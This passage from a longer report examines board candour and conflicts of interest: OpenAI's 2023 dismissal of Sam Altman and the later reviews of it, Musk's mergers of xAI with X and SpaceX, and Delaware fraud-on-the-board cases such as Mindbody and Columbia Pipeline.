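WilmerHale was more critical of the board's methods. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This seems inconsistent with the "deliberative review process" described in the November statement. Sutskever also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

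OpenAI has published only its own summary of WilmerHale's review, and accounts differ on whether a full written report exists. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report". The New Yorker later reported that WilmerHale produced no written report, according to *Investigative report labels OpenAI’s Sam Altman a sociopath*, a hostile summary of the magazine's article. The accounts may be compatible, since lawyers can report orally and OpenAI's summary says WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times.

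Six insiders alleged that the law firm wrote nothing down so that its findings on Altman's integrity would not come out. A less sinister explanation is that companies facing lawsuits often avoid creating documents that an opponent might obtain. In either case, outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers investigated or what they concluded about each one. The review covered 30,000 documents, which suggests it was thorough, but outsiders have to rely on a summary from a board that had just decided to keep Altman.

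The new board strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline would give an officer in Murati's position another way to raise a concern without going through the chief executive.

### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, a few weeks before the trial evidence, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Farrow said they had spoken to more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague of Altman's. They also reviewed internal memos that had not been public.

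Farrow and Marantz drew on material that both Sutskever and Amodei had compiled. The journalists described it as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They also found that people close to Altman had privately questioned whether he could be trusted to lead a company with such powerful technology.

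Amodei's notes matter because he left OpenAI almost three years before Sutskever wrote his memo. If he recorded similar behaviour then, his account does not depend on Murati's screenshots from 2023. But he leads OpenAI's main competitor, and he had fallen out with OpenAI's management before he left. Sutskever's memo adds less, since the board already had it in 2023. The 100 people who spoke to the magazine were not under oath or cross-examined, so their number alone does not make the allegations more reliable than the trial testimony.

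### Why a pattern is harder to prove than a lie

A single lie can be fairly simple to prove. If Altman had written to the directors that the legal department had approved skipping a review, and Kwon had written the opposite to Altman the day before, the two emails would be most of the proof needed, and the remaining question would be whether Altman had read Kwon's message. A pattern is harder to prove because no central document establishes it. Each incident has its own witnesses and possible excuse, and each may be too minor to count as material.

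Suppose a director knows of five incidents and thinks each is 40% likely to have involved deliberate deception. In an American civil case, a claimant must usually show that an allegation is more likely true than not, so a claim based on any one incident would fail. But if the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one involved deliberate deception is about 92%, so the director would be right to distrust the chief executive even though a court could not identify which incidents were deceptive.

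That calculation holds only if the incidents are independent. If all five accounts come from one colleague whose judgement is unreliable, they may all be wrong for the same reason, and the 92% could fall to little more than 40%. Much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so interviews with Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon would have been worth a few days' delay, because each could have confirmed or contradicted an incident without relying on her.

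OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman without meeting a court's standard, but they still had to persuade employees and investors that they had good reason, and an unexplained reference to candour was not enough. A board that begins to doubt its chief executive can make later disputes easier to settle by asking specific questions in writing, such as whether a named model has passed its safety review. The board could then check the company's records to see whether the answer was false.

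## When one person controls both sides: Musk's AI mergers

OpenAI's former directors complained that they knew too little about Altman's interests. Directors of Elon Musk's companies would struggle to make the same complaint, because he openly runs several businesses that trade with, invest in and merge with one another. Disclosing a conflict of interest that everyone already knows about settles very little. A court would look instead at whether the directors who approved a deal were independent and fully informed, and whether the price was fair.

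Candour still matters, because someone who runs both companies may know things about the company being sold that the buyer's directors do not, such as how soon the seller will run out of cash. This was an issue when Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, bought SolarCity.

### SolarCity: a flawed process and a fair price

In 2016, Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel installer, for $2.6 billion in Tesla shares. Musk owned about 22% of each company and sat on both boards, according to McGuireWoods' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Tesla’s 2016 Acquisition of SolarCity* (2023). Two of his cousins had founded SolarCity.

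Because Musk held equal stakes in both companies, a high price alone would have gained him little. If Tesla overpaid by $500 million, his SolarCity shares would gain about $110 million and his Tesla shares would lose about the same amount. But SolarCity was short of cash, and its failure would have hurt his family and his reputation, which gave him reasons to want the deal that Tesla's other shareholders did not have.

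Some Tesla stockholders sued for more than $13 billion. The other directors settled for $60 million, which left Musk as the only defendant. The Court of Chancery assumed, without deciding, that he was a controller and applied the entire fairness test, according to Justia's *In Re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*.

The process had flaws. Tesla's board did not set up a committee of independent directors to negotiate the deal. Musk pressed it on the board more than once and discussed it with Tesla's managers and the board's bankers. The trial judge, Joseph Slights, concluded that Musk had been more involved than someone with his conflict should have been, and that the board had not fully dealt with other directors' conflicts.

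Musk won anyway in April 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously affirmed the decision in June 2023. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. S’holder Litig*, Tesla's board had been discussing a solar acquisition since March 2015, so the idea fitted an existing plan. An independent director, Robyn Denholm, led the board's work on the deal. The board's bankers discovered SolarCity's cash shortage, and Tesla cut its offer from 0.122–0.131 Tesla shares per SolarCity share to 0.110. Most votes from shareholders without a stake in the outcome favoured the purchase.

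The claimants based their case on the claim that SolarCity was insolvent. Slights rejected that claim and found that SolarCity was worth at least what Tesla paid. Baker Botts' *Entire Fairness* reports that the Supreme Court was somewhat dissatisfied with his decision but treated the fairness of the price as most important. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Tesla’s Acquisition of SolarCity as “Entirely Fair”* adds that a board may have legitimate reasons not to use the strongest safeguards.

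Evidence that a controller interfered with the deal process can help shareholders get to trial, but to win damages they usually also need evidence that the company overpaid, such as cash-flow forecasts or an independent valuation. The process also affects how much weight the price deserves, because a price that independent directors bargained down after learning bad news is better evidence of fair value than one the controller suggested and nobody tested.

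### From X to SpaceX

Musk's AI lab, xAI, made three deals with his other companies in less than a year. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives the dates of the two mergers and Musk's positions. The values for X are those Musk announced at the time.

| Date | Transaction | Value | Musk's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
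| March 2025 | xAI bought the social network X | xAI $80 billion; X $33 billion after debt | Chief executive and director of xAI; chief technology officer and director of X |
| January 2026 | Tesla agreed to invest in xAI | $2 billion | Chief executive and director of both |
| February 2026 | SpaceX bought xAI | SpaceX $1 trillion; xAI $250 billion | Chief executive and director of both |
| June 2026 | SpaceX offered shares to the public | $135 a share (expected price) | Chief executive and chairman, with 82.4% of the votes after the offering |

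SpaceX's accounts treat both mergers as deals between companies "under common control". This is an accounting term, not the legal test for a controller, but it would make it awkward for Musk to argue, as he did over SolarCity, that he did not control the buyer.

In its chapter on related-party transactions, SpaceX does not mention a special committee or a vote by outside shareholders for either merger. The boards may still have used such safeguards. When xAI bought X, both companies were private, so there was no market price to compare with the values Musk announced. By his figures, X's shareholders were entitled to about 29% of the combined company.

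Tesla is a public company, and in November 2025 its shareholders voted on a non-binding proposal to invest in xAI. The proposal drew more votes for than against, but there were many abstentions. The vote took place before the terms existed, so it cannot show that shareholders accepted the price.

After SpaceX bought xAI, Tesla received government clearance to convert its xAI investment into SpaceX shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission reviews such deals for their effect on competition, not for fairness to shareholders. The conversion gave Tesla 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, worth about $2.6 billion at $135 each. That paper gain would make it hard for a Tesla shareholder to prove a loss, regardless of how the board approved the investment.

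### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

SpaceX and xAI signed their merger agreement on 31 January 2026 and completed the deal two days later. Morgan Stanley worked for both sides, according to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima. The bank estimated that SpaceX could be worth up to $1.26 trillion and xAI up to $294 billion. Each board then settled on a round-number valuation for its own company.

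In a merger paid for in shares, the ratio between the two companies' values matters more than either value. With the companies valued at $1 trillion and $250 billion, xAI's shareholders were entitled to 20% of the combined company. The top values in the bank's two ranges would have given them about 19%, so the boards' ratio was close to the bank's. But one bank advising both sides is a weak check on a deal between two companies with the same chief executive.

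The harder issue is whether xAI was worth $250 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. If SpaceX was worth $1 trillion but xAI only $125 billion, SpaceX's shareholders would have given up 20% of a $1.125 trillion company, or $225 billion, in exchange for xAI. Someone who owned the same percentage of both companies would have lost nothing, but an investor with 1% of SpaceX and no xAI shares would have lost $1 billion.

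SpaceX also took over Musk's xAI pay award in the merger. He received 25.2 million SpaceX shares under it, worth $3.4 billion at $135 each, because xAI had already met the first target. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the award and those shares, and gave him 302 million restricted shares instead. He can already vote these shares, but he can keep them only if the company reaches certain market values and builds very large data centres in space. Independent directors judging the merger would have needed to know about the xAI award, because other shareholders would receive nothing under it.

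SpaceX had directors who might have served on an independent committee. Donald Harrison, Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek were on the board when the companies signed, and SpaceX classifies all three as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Those rules mainly concern a director's ties to SpaceX, not to Musk. Jurvetson spent 11 years on Tesla's board, and Nosek co-founded PayPal with Musk.

A fourth director, Antonio Gracias, had a more direct interest. His investment firm, Valor, leases computing equipment to xAI under three agreements worth $20.2 billion over their full terms, and xAI was already paying Valor in 2025. Merging xAI with a richer company made Valor more likely to receive the rest of that money. SpaceX does not classify Gracias as independent, and its chapter on related-party transactions does not record whether he voted on the merger.

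Robert Little, a lawyer who co-led the deal for SpaceX, told an interviewer that his team had to "tackle related party transaction issues" but did not explain how (Gibson Dunn, 2026). The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability, cites the columnist Matt Levine, who wrote that a merger of two public Musk companies would ordinarily involve a special committee, outside advisers and a shareholder vote. Even then, he wrote, "someone would probably own the shares, dislike the merger, and sue."

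### What the prospectus discloses

Public investors got a detailed account of the dealings between Musk's companies only when SpaceX prepared to list. In 2025 xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, mostly large batteries called Megapacks, and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX itself spent $147 million at Tesla in 2025, including about $131 million on Cybertrucks at the suggested retail price, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026).

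SpaceX states that its own purchases from Tesla were on terms at least as good as an unrelated customer could get. It doesn't say the same about xAI's much larger purchases. The omission doesn't show that xAI overpaid, but a shareholder would want to compare what xAI paid for Megapacks with what Tesla charges other buyers.

SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy on related-party transactions when it listed, four months after it bought xAI. Under the policy, its audit committee must approve or reject such deals, and any member with an interest in a deal must stay out of the discussion and the vote. The committee was to start with two members, Jurvetson and Randy Glein. Musk will be able to elect every director, so the committee's members will depend on him for their seats.

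### The Tesla shareholders' suit over xAI

Two groups of Tesla shareholders had already sued in Delaware on Tesla's behalf in June 2024, alleging that Musk had breached his duties by starting xAI while running Tesla. The plaintiffs in one suit called it "preposterous" that he could start a competitor with his board's apparent approval and then divert talent and resources to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024).

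The shareholders alleged that Musk took a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla, diverted microchips meant for Tesla to X and xAI, and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion* reports their allegation that at least 11 employees had left Tesla for xAI. The shareholders also accused the other directors of failing to supervise him.

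Musk and the directors replied that the shareholders had not shown that Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in developing a chatbot. They described the other complaints as attacks on routine business judgments that had produced no unfair profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors*.

Delaware's main precedent on such opportunities is Broz v. Cellular Information Systems (1996). An officer generally may not take an opportunity if the company could afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, the company has an interest in it, and taking it would conflict with the officer's duties. An officer who first offers the opportunity to the board is much safer. Musk founded xAI openly, but the Tesla directors' knowledge of xAI would not show that he had offered Tesla the opportunity.

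Tesla develops self-driving software, so AI is part of its business, though chatbots are less closely related to that business. Tesla's later investment in xAI gives the shareholders' argument some support, because it suggests Tesla saw value in the lab's work. But a company can reasonably invest in a business it would not have built itself.

The claims about staff, chips and data don't depend on whether Tesla wanted a chatbot. If Musk sent Tesla's chips to xAI, the important questions would be whether Tesla needed them at the time, what it received in return, and whether its directors knew. Musk's role at xAI was public knowledge, but the board may not have known about a particular shipment.

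No court has decided any of this. On 13 April 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the suits, along with an earlier one about Musk's sales of Tesla stock, because Tesla's bylaws now require such cases to go to a Texas court. According to her opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), Tesla announced in April 2024 that it planned to move to Texas, and its shareholders approved the move and the new bylaw on 13 June, hours after one group filed its suit and three days after the other group filed.

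The shareholders argued that the old bylaw, which required them to sue in Delaware, still applied. David held that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court, and that Tesla had announced the change before they sued. Tesla conceded that Delaware law would still govern the merits of claims about events before the move, so the shareholders could pursue those claims in Texas under Delaware's rules on loyalty. They feared, however, that Tesla would ask for less favourable procedural rules there.

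Jessica Erickson, a law professor, worries that companies will copy the tactic. Shareholders usually ask for a company's records before suing, and she told Bloomberg Law that a company facing a damaging request could quickly reincorporate elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* also quotes Lawrence Hamermesh, who thinks judges have enough discretion to stop this. He attributes Tesla's move to Musk's anger at a Delaware judge who struck down his pay package.

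SpaceX's shareholders would find it harder to bring a similar claim. The company's charter gives up its interest in many business opportunities that come to its directors, and allows Musk to compete with it. The main exception is an opportunity that comes to a director or officer solely in that role.

### What changes in Texas and Nevada

Since 2025 Texas has allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3%, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, chose the full 3%, worth about $53 billion at the expected offer price. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but that would take about 71% of the shares on sale in the offering. Among SpaceX's directors and executives, only Musk and Gracias (through Valor's funds) hold that much, and both have interests on the other side of SpaceX's deals. A federal court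 has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

Investors who first bought shares in June face a further obstacle to challenging the February merger, because Texas generally requires shareholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the events took place. SpaceX's bylaws also send most disputes to the Texas Business Court and rule out jury trials and class actions.

Texas also lets a company ask a court, at the start of a related-party transaction, to rule that the members of a special committee are independent. Anyone who challenges their independence later must produce new facts. This encourages companies to use a committee and challengers to look for ties that its members did not disclose.

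Nevada, where xAI was incorporated, limits lawsuits more through what claimants must prove than through who can sue. Its statute generally shields directors and officers from damages unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Texas has a similar rule for listed companies, and a conflict of interest alone is not enough to make a director or officer liable.

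In Delaware, Musk had to defend the fairness of the SolarCity price. If a listed Texas company made the same purchase, shareholders who proved that it overpaid could still lose unless they also proved that the people responsible had acted dishonestly or knowingly broken the law.

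## How courts decide that an executive misled the board

Fraud on the board occurs when a disloyal insider misleads the directors, by lies or by silence, in a way that distorts their decision. Delaware courts have developed the idea mostly in lawsuits over company sales in which an officer favoured one buyer. In some of these cases, a judge made findings after trial about what the executive hid and the harm this caused, but no court has made such findings about OpenAI.

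### The elements of the claim

The claimant must prove four things. First, the executive had a personal interest that conflicted with the organisation's. Second, the executive lied to the directors, told them a half-truth or withheld something from them. Third, the fact misrepresented or withheld was material. Fourth, the deception affected the board's decision, for example by leading directors to trust a negotiator they would otherwise have replaced.

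A conflict of interest is not enough by itself to prove the claim, as Halper, Shriver and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court Applies Corwin to Dismiss Fiduciary Duty Claims*. The executive must also have acted disloyally. But the claimant need not show that the board was weak or careless, because a clever insider can deceive a diligent board too.

These elements would exclude some of the complaints from OpenAI's former directors. A claim over the launch of ChatGPT would probably fail for lack of a personal interest. Altman's alleged lie that McCauley wanted Toner off the board would pass that test, but the board did not remove Toner, so the lie does not seem to have changed its decision.

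The doctrine goes back to Mills Acquisition v. Macmillan (1989), a Delaware Supreme Court case about the auction of the publisher Macmillan. A manager with a personal interest in the outcome told his favoured bidder the price and form of a rival's first-round bid. That bidder then offered slightly more and demanded that Macmillan stop looking for other buyers. The directors did not know about the tip, so they could not restore a fair contest.

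The theory remained obscure until 2018, when the same court cited Macmillan in a footnote to a two-page order in Kahn v. Stern. Shareholders who seek damages after a sale usually have to allege serious misconduct by most of the directors, because companies can shield directors from damages for carelessness. *What Is Fraud on the Board* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2021) explains that the footnote confirmed that a case can go ahead if a single conflicted insider deceived the whole board. Delaware's courts discussed the theory at length in at least eight published opinions over the next three years.

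Friedlander (2019), in *Confronting the Problem of Fraud on the Board*, argues that shareholder lawsuits over deals should concentrate on fraud on the board. Courts now usually defer to independent directors and to shareholders who have voted with full information. This deference makes sense only if nobody deceived them, and executives, controlling shareholders and bankers all have reasons to try. If the deception goes undetected, the board passes the false account on to shareholders, who rely on it when they vote. Friedlander therefore wants shareholders to be able to inspect emails and other electronic records from the time of the deal, because otherwise they have only the official account, which the defendants wrote.

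Friedlander is a shareholders' lawyer who later argued the Mindbody appeal for them, so he has a professional interest in preserving such claims. But his reasoning has become more relevant since 2025, when Senate Bill 21 made a committee's informed approval enough to protect most conflicted deals and narrowed shareholders' access to company records.

### Mindbody

In February 2019 the private equity firm Vista bought Mindbody, which sold software to gyms, spas and salons, for $36.50 a share. Shareholders sued Richard Stollmeyer, Mindbody's founder and chief executive, and the Court of Chancery found him liable after a trial. On appeal, neither he nor Vista disputed the court's detailed findings of fact, which Justice Valihura (2024) recounts in the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation*.

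Stollmeyer wanted cash soon. He said that 98% of his net worth was in Mindbody stock, which he could sell only in small amounts. He had pledged $3 million to a college, still owed $2.4 million of it, and was drawing on a line of credit. His special voting shares gave him 19.8% of the votes, but they were due to convert into ordinary shares in October 2021, which would leave him with less than 4%. He was also exhausted from running the company.

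Besides a quick exit, Vista offered him the prospect of making more money after a sale. In October 2018 he attended Vista's conference for executives. According to a presentation there, managers of Vista's companies had earned $488.6 million since 2017. He texted a colleague that the presentations were "mind blowing/inspiring". He later told his financial adviser that after a sale to Vista he could make as much in three years as he had made the first time.

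Stollmeyer was a large shareholder and also stood to gain from a higher price, but the court was not persuaded by the defendants' argument that this aligned him with the other shareholders. Other shareholders could wait for a better offer and had no prospect of a job with Vista, so they had less reason to accept a lower price for a fast sale.

In early September, before the board had authorised him to explore a sale, Stollmeyer told Vista that he wanted to find a "good home" for his company, Mindbody. The next day he told the directors that he had met Vista, but not that he had made that remark. On 15 October, Vista expressed interest in buying Mindbody. Stollmeyer told his management team two days later and asked them not to discuss it with the directors, most of whom did not hear about it until 23 October or later.

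At the end of October, a board committee adopted rules that required managers to get permission before contacting possible buyers. On 10 November, Stollmeyer called Vista anyway and revealed that Mindbody would run a sale process. His banker, Jeff Chang, had already told Vista that Stollmeyer wanted at least $40 a share.

Vista was not supposed to hear about the process until 30 November, and the other private equity firms heard a few days after that. By then Vista had spent weeks preparing, using a $960,000 market study it had commissioned in October. It made an offer three days after bidders got access to Mindbody's confidential data, and gave the board 24 hours to accept. The last remaining rival said it needed two more weeks.

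The directors knew that Stollmeyer had met Vista, had gone to its conference and wanted to step down within two or three years, but they did not know about his need for cash, the two tips or Vista's head start. They were also unaware that Mindbody's largest shareholder, the investment firm IVP, wanted to sell, even though an IVP partner chaired the committee overseeing the sale. The trial judge wrote, "Directors can manage conflicts if they are aware of them."

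Much of the proof came from Vista's files. Nicolas Stahl, who worked on the deal for Vista, had written a summary of the September meeting that included the phrase "good home". Stollmeyer testified that he would not have said that and would never have called Mindbody "my company". The judge did not believe him, partly because Stollmeyer had said "my company" in a podcast interview.

The evidence for the price tip was a text message, "he wants 40 min", which a Vista executive sent to Stahl after a five-minute call with Chang. The defendants suggested that the message might concern a different company, but the texts immediately before and after it were about Mindbody. An early draft of a presentation for Vista's investment committee stated that Vista had learned of the sale process in late October. Stahl then texted the person preparing it, "dont tell them about process", and the final version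 gave the official date of 30 November.

The evidence for the other tip came from Stollmeyer himself, who admitted in his deposition that he had told Vista about the process on 10 November. At trial he tried to withdraw the admission, saying that long questioning had confused him, but he had given the answer on the morning of the second day and had never corrected the transcript. Without Vista's messages and his own testimony, the shareholders would have had little evidence to contradict his account, so lost messages can decide such cases.

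The shareholders asked for damages based on a price of $40. The judge found too little evidence for that figure but concluded that Vista would have paid $37.50, so shareholders had lost $1 a share, or more than $35 million in total before interest. Vista's investment committee had authorised bids of up to $40. Its employees had bet on whether the final price would be above or below $37.50, which the executive leading the deal had called "a good guess".

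In December 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the award against Stollmeyer. When a company is sold for cash, its directors and officers must seek the best value reasonably available, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. Stollmeyer had breached his duty of loyalty by favouring Vista in the sale process for personal reasons. A fully informed shareholder vote can normally restore the business judgment rule, but this vote did not protect him because he had kept material facts from the board, which therefore could not pass them on to shareholders. The court also upheld the finding that he had breached his duty to shareholders by allowing them to receive a misleading account of the sale.

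The court reversed the judgment that Vista had aided and abetted that second breach. The merger agreement required Vista to point out material omissions in the document sent to shareholders. Its staff read the drafts and suggested no changes, but the justices held that this silence was not active help. The shareholders had also accused Vista of helping Stollmeyer tilt the sale itself, but they raised that claim too late for the trial court to consider it.

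### Columbia Pipeline and the buyer's knowledge

The Supreme Court returned to the buyer's liability six months later. TransCanada, a Canadian energy company, had bought Columbia Pipeline in 2016 for $25.50 a share. *In re Columbia Pipeline Group, Inc. Merger Litigation* (Traynor, 2025) explains that Columbia's chief executive, Robert Skaggs, and its chief financial officer, Stephen Smith, planned to retire that year. A sale would greatly increase their retirement benefits. Skaggs received $26.8 million, including $17.9 million because of the sale, and Smith received $10.9 million, including $7.5 million because of the sale.

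Smith had known TransCanada's lead negotiator, François Poirier, since 1999. In November 2015 Columbia's board rejected two bids as too low and told management to end the sale process. Smith then told Poirier, without the board's permission, that management would probably want to resume talks in a few months. He later sent Poirier 190 pages of confidential information, again without approval. At a meeting in January, he handed over his own talking points and told Poirier that TransCanada was unlikely to face competition.

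The directors also did not know that the bidders had agreed not to make a new offer, or ask permission to make one, unless the board invited them in writing. So they could not tell whether rivals had lost interest or were complying with the agreements. In March 2016 TransCanada indicated that it might pay $26 a share. A newspaper then reported the talks, Smith told Poirier that his board was "freaking out", and TransCanada cut its offer to $25.50, which Columbia's board accepted.

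The Court of Chancery found that Skaggs and Smith had breached their duty of loyalty by putting their retirement ahead of the best available price, and that the board had supervised them too loosely. The two men had already settled for $79 million, so TransCanada was the only defendant at trial. The judge calculated that the $26 offer, which was partly in shares, would have been worth $26.50 by the time the sale closed, $1 more than shareholders received. The total shortfall was $398 million, and he held TransCanada responsible for half, about $199 million.

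In an earlier case about the same merger, the court had found that the fair value of the shares was $25.50. It still awarded damages in the later case because it thought loyal officers would have obtained a higher price. An executive who misleads the board can therefore owe damages even if the price was fair.

The Supreme Court reversed the entire judgment against TransCanada in June 2025. The trial judge had found that TransCanada should have known about the officers' disloyalty, which the justices held was not enough. They applied the standard the court had set in Mindbody, after the Columbia trial: a buyer is liable only if it actually knows that the executive is breaching a duty and that its own conduct is wrongful.

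TransCanada had calculated the officers' payouts and understood that they wanted to sell. But the officers had also rejected several offers above the market price, which made them look like ordinary negotiators. Lawyers on both sides believed that the companies' informal contacts were allowed. The justices also disagreed with the trial judge's finding that the two sides had reached a deal at $26, because TransCanada had attached conditions and Columbia's board had never voted to accept. They left in place the findings against Skaggs and Smith, which TransCanada had not challenged.

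The two rulings leave an investor or partner plenty of room to bargain hard with a conflicted executive. The buyer may bluff, exploit the other side's inexperience and take advantage of its eagerness to sell. Wechkin's *Delaware Supreme Court Continues to Narrow Aiding and Abetting Liability for Acquirers* identifies three kinds of conduct that could create liability: colluding with the executive, creating the conflict of interest, and encouraging the executive to breach a duty. The court also left open the possibility of liability under a general category of substantial assistance.

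Suppose an investor negotiating for a stake in an AI lab learns that the chief executive owns part of one of the lab's suppliers. That knowledge alone would not make the investor liable, because the board might know about the holding too. The investor would face a much greater risk of liability if it offered the chief executive private shares and asked for the offer to stay secret, or if it helped write a briefing that hid the offer from the directors. A court can infer actual knowledge from circumstantial evidence, such as the documents an investor held or the conversations it attended. In the AI industry, Musk has accused Microsoft of aiding a breach at OpenAI.

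One drawback of the actual-knowledge rule is that it gives investors little reason to ask whether the board knows about a conflict. The justices were more concerned that a buyer might not bid at all if it could be sued for failing to notice disloyalty on the seller's side. A buyer cannot see what happens in the seller's boardroom, and it owes its own shareholders the lowest price it can get.

Boards can partly protect themselves by contract. A lab could require an investor to disclose every benefit it has offered the lab's executives. If the investor broke that promise, the lab could sue for breach of contract without proving that the investor knowingly helped the executive breach a duty.

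The courts are stricter with a board's own advisers. In RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a bank that had deliberately misled the directors who hired it. The bank had information the directors lacked, whereas Stollmeyer knew everything Vista knew about his dealings with it. Friedlander would go further and let shareholders sue any outsider who corrupts a board's decision, even if no director or officer breached a duty.

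### The case against Paratek's executives

Similar allegations failed in DrugCrafters v. Loh, which concerned the 2023 sale of the drug maker Paratek to the investment firms Gurnet Point and Novo Holdings. The deal was worth $462 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paratek Leaders Beat Challenge to $462 Million Novo-Gurnet Deal* (2025). Five executives held 80% of a $50 million bonus pool that depended on sales of Paratek's antibiotic. Shareholders alleged that the executives had delayed selling the company to increase their bonuses, then steered it to buyers who would keep some of them employed.

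In November 2025 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case before trial. It assumed that the executives had a conflict of interest, but found that the complaint did not adequately allege that they had withheld a material fact from the board. Halper and colleagues report that the directors knew about the bonus plan and the possible jobs. The directors had also barred discussions about those jobs until the parties agreed on a price.

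The shareholders pointed to early contacts with Gurnet Point. It first met Paratek's chief executive, Evan Loh, in January 2022, but the committee handling the sale did not hear about the contacts until late November, a far longer delay than Stollmeyer's eight days. However, the discussions had been general, and the committee still had more than six months before it signed a deal. Stollmeyer's delay, by contrast, came just as Vista was starting to get ahead of other bidders, who did not know there was a contest. Halper and colleagues still think Paratek's managers should probably have told the board sooner.

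The shareholders also alleged two improper disclosures to Gurnet Point. The first seemed to concern a study of the antibiotic, but Paratek published the results days later, months before Gurnet Point made an offer. The second was a remark by Loh, two days before the signing, that a rival had become more active. By then the committee had set a deadline for bids, which the rival had said it could not meet. Even if Loh should have kept quiet, the shareholders could not explain how his remark had changed the result.

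| | Mindbody | Columbia Pipeline | DrugCrafters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Quick cash, and a job with the buyer | Retirement with larger payouts | Bonuses and continued jobs |
| What the board did not know | The chief executive's need for cash, two tips, the buyer's head start | Unauthorised contacts, restrictions on rival bidders | No material fact adequately alleged |
| Documents | Texts, meeting notes and altered drafts | Emails, texts and talking points | Company records obtained before the lawsuit |
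| Result for executives | Liable for $1 a share | Settled for $79 million; court found disloyalty | Claim dismissed |
| Result for buyer | Judgment reversed | $199 million judgment reversed | Not sued |

The motives in the three cases are similar, so they do not explain the different results. Paratek's executives won because their directors knew about the conflicts and still controlled the sale.

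### When the organisation is a charity

The first three elements of fraud on the board fit a restructured charity fairly well. A nonprofit executive can have a hidden interest and mislead directors about a material fact, as Stollmeyer did. Harm is harder to prove. In a cash sale, directors seek the best price, so a court can compare what shareholders received with what the buyer would have paid. A charity's directors might reasonably accept a smaller share of a business in return for more control over it.

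A court could still measure some losses. An executive might hide an investor's promise of private shares, and the charity's board might then accept 26% of a business worth $500 billion. If the investor's internal messages showed that it would have let the charity keep 27%, the loss would be $5 billion. Such messages would serve the same purpose as the evidence of what Vista was willing to pay. Without them, a court would have to guess, and the Mindbody judge refused to base damages on $40 a share even though Vista had approved bids up to that amount.

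No market sets a price for a weaker veto over the release of dangerous models, or for the loss of the power to dismiss a chief executive. Delaware's courts have some flexibility when a loss is hard to calculate. After the Weinberger ruling on fairness, the Court of Chancery could not work out the shareholders' loss precisely, but it awarded them $1 a share on a $21 deal because "equity will not suffer a wrong without a remedy". However, that judge had evidence that the buyer would still have done well at $22. The Mindbody trial court used the same approach for the misleading account sent to shareholders, and Delaware's Supreme Court did not decide whether that was right.

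A charity may therefore find it easier to recover what the executive gained than to prove what it lost. In the investor example, a court could value the private shares even if it could not value the charity's lost control. Where California's self-dealing rules apply, the court could order a director who broke them to hand over the profits. The charity might prefer to regain control, but other investors may already have put in money under the new terms. An attorney general who discovers the deception before the deal closes can still press for different terms. Both states' attorneys general pressed for different terms over OpenAI's first plan.

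## Musk v. Altman: the evidence, and why the claims failed on timing

Musk sued OpenAI as a donor, over promises he said its founders had made to him. He had left the board in February 2018, a year before OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, so he was not complaining that executives had kept facts from him as a director. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 accused him of misleading the board, a different wrong that needs different proof. Musk's lawyers used testimony from some of those directors to attack Altman's credibility at trial, but the jury did not have to decide what the board had been entitled to know.

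The self-dealing complaint that Musk and Zilis brought on OpenAI's behalf was more closely related to the duty of candour, but the judge dismissed it in March 2025.

### The claims that reached trial

By November 2024 the complaint contained 26 claims, many of them about competition. Judge Gonzalez Rogers put the claims about OpenAI's charitable mission first, and three of those went to the jury.

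The main claim was that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so Musk first had to show that his gifts had created one. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), the judge told jurors that a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as a hospital's research on a particular disease, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI would share its technology openly and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said the money was general support.

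Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the same defendants had received a benefit at his expense and unfairly kept it. His third claim was that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust.

Musk had also sued for fraud and constructive fraud. For fraud, he would have had to prove that the defendants knowingly misled him, that they meant him to rely on what they said, and that he reasonably did so and lost money. Constructive fraud required a breach of a duty they owed him, and concealment could be such a breach. Both claims had survived OpenAI's attempt to end the case in January 2026, but Musk then proposed dropping them, and the judge dismissed them on 24 April, three days before jury selection.

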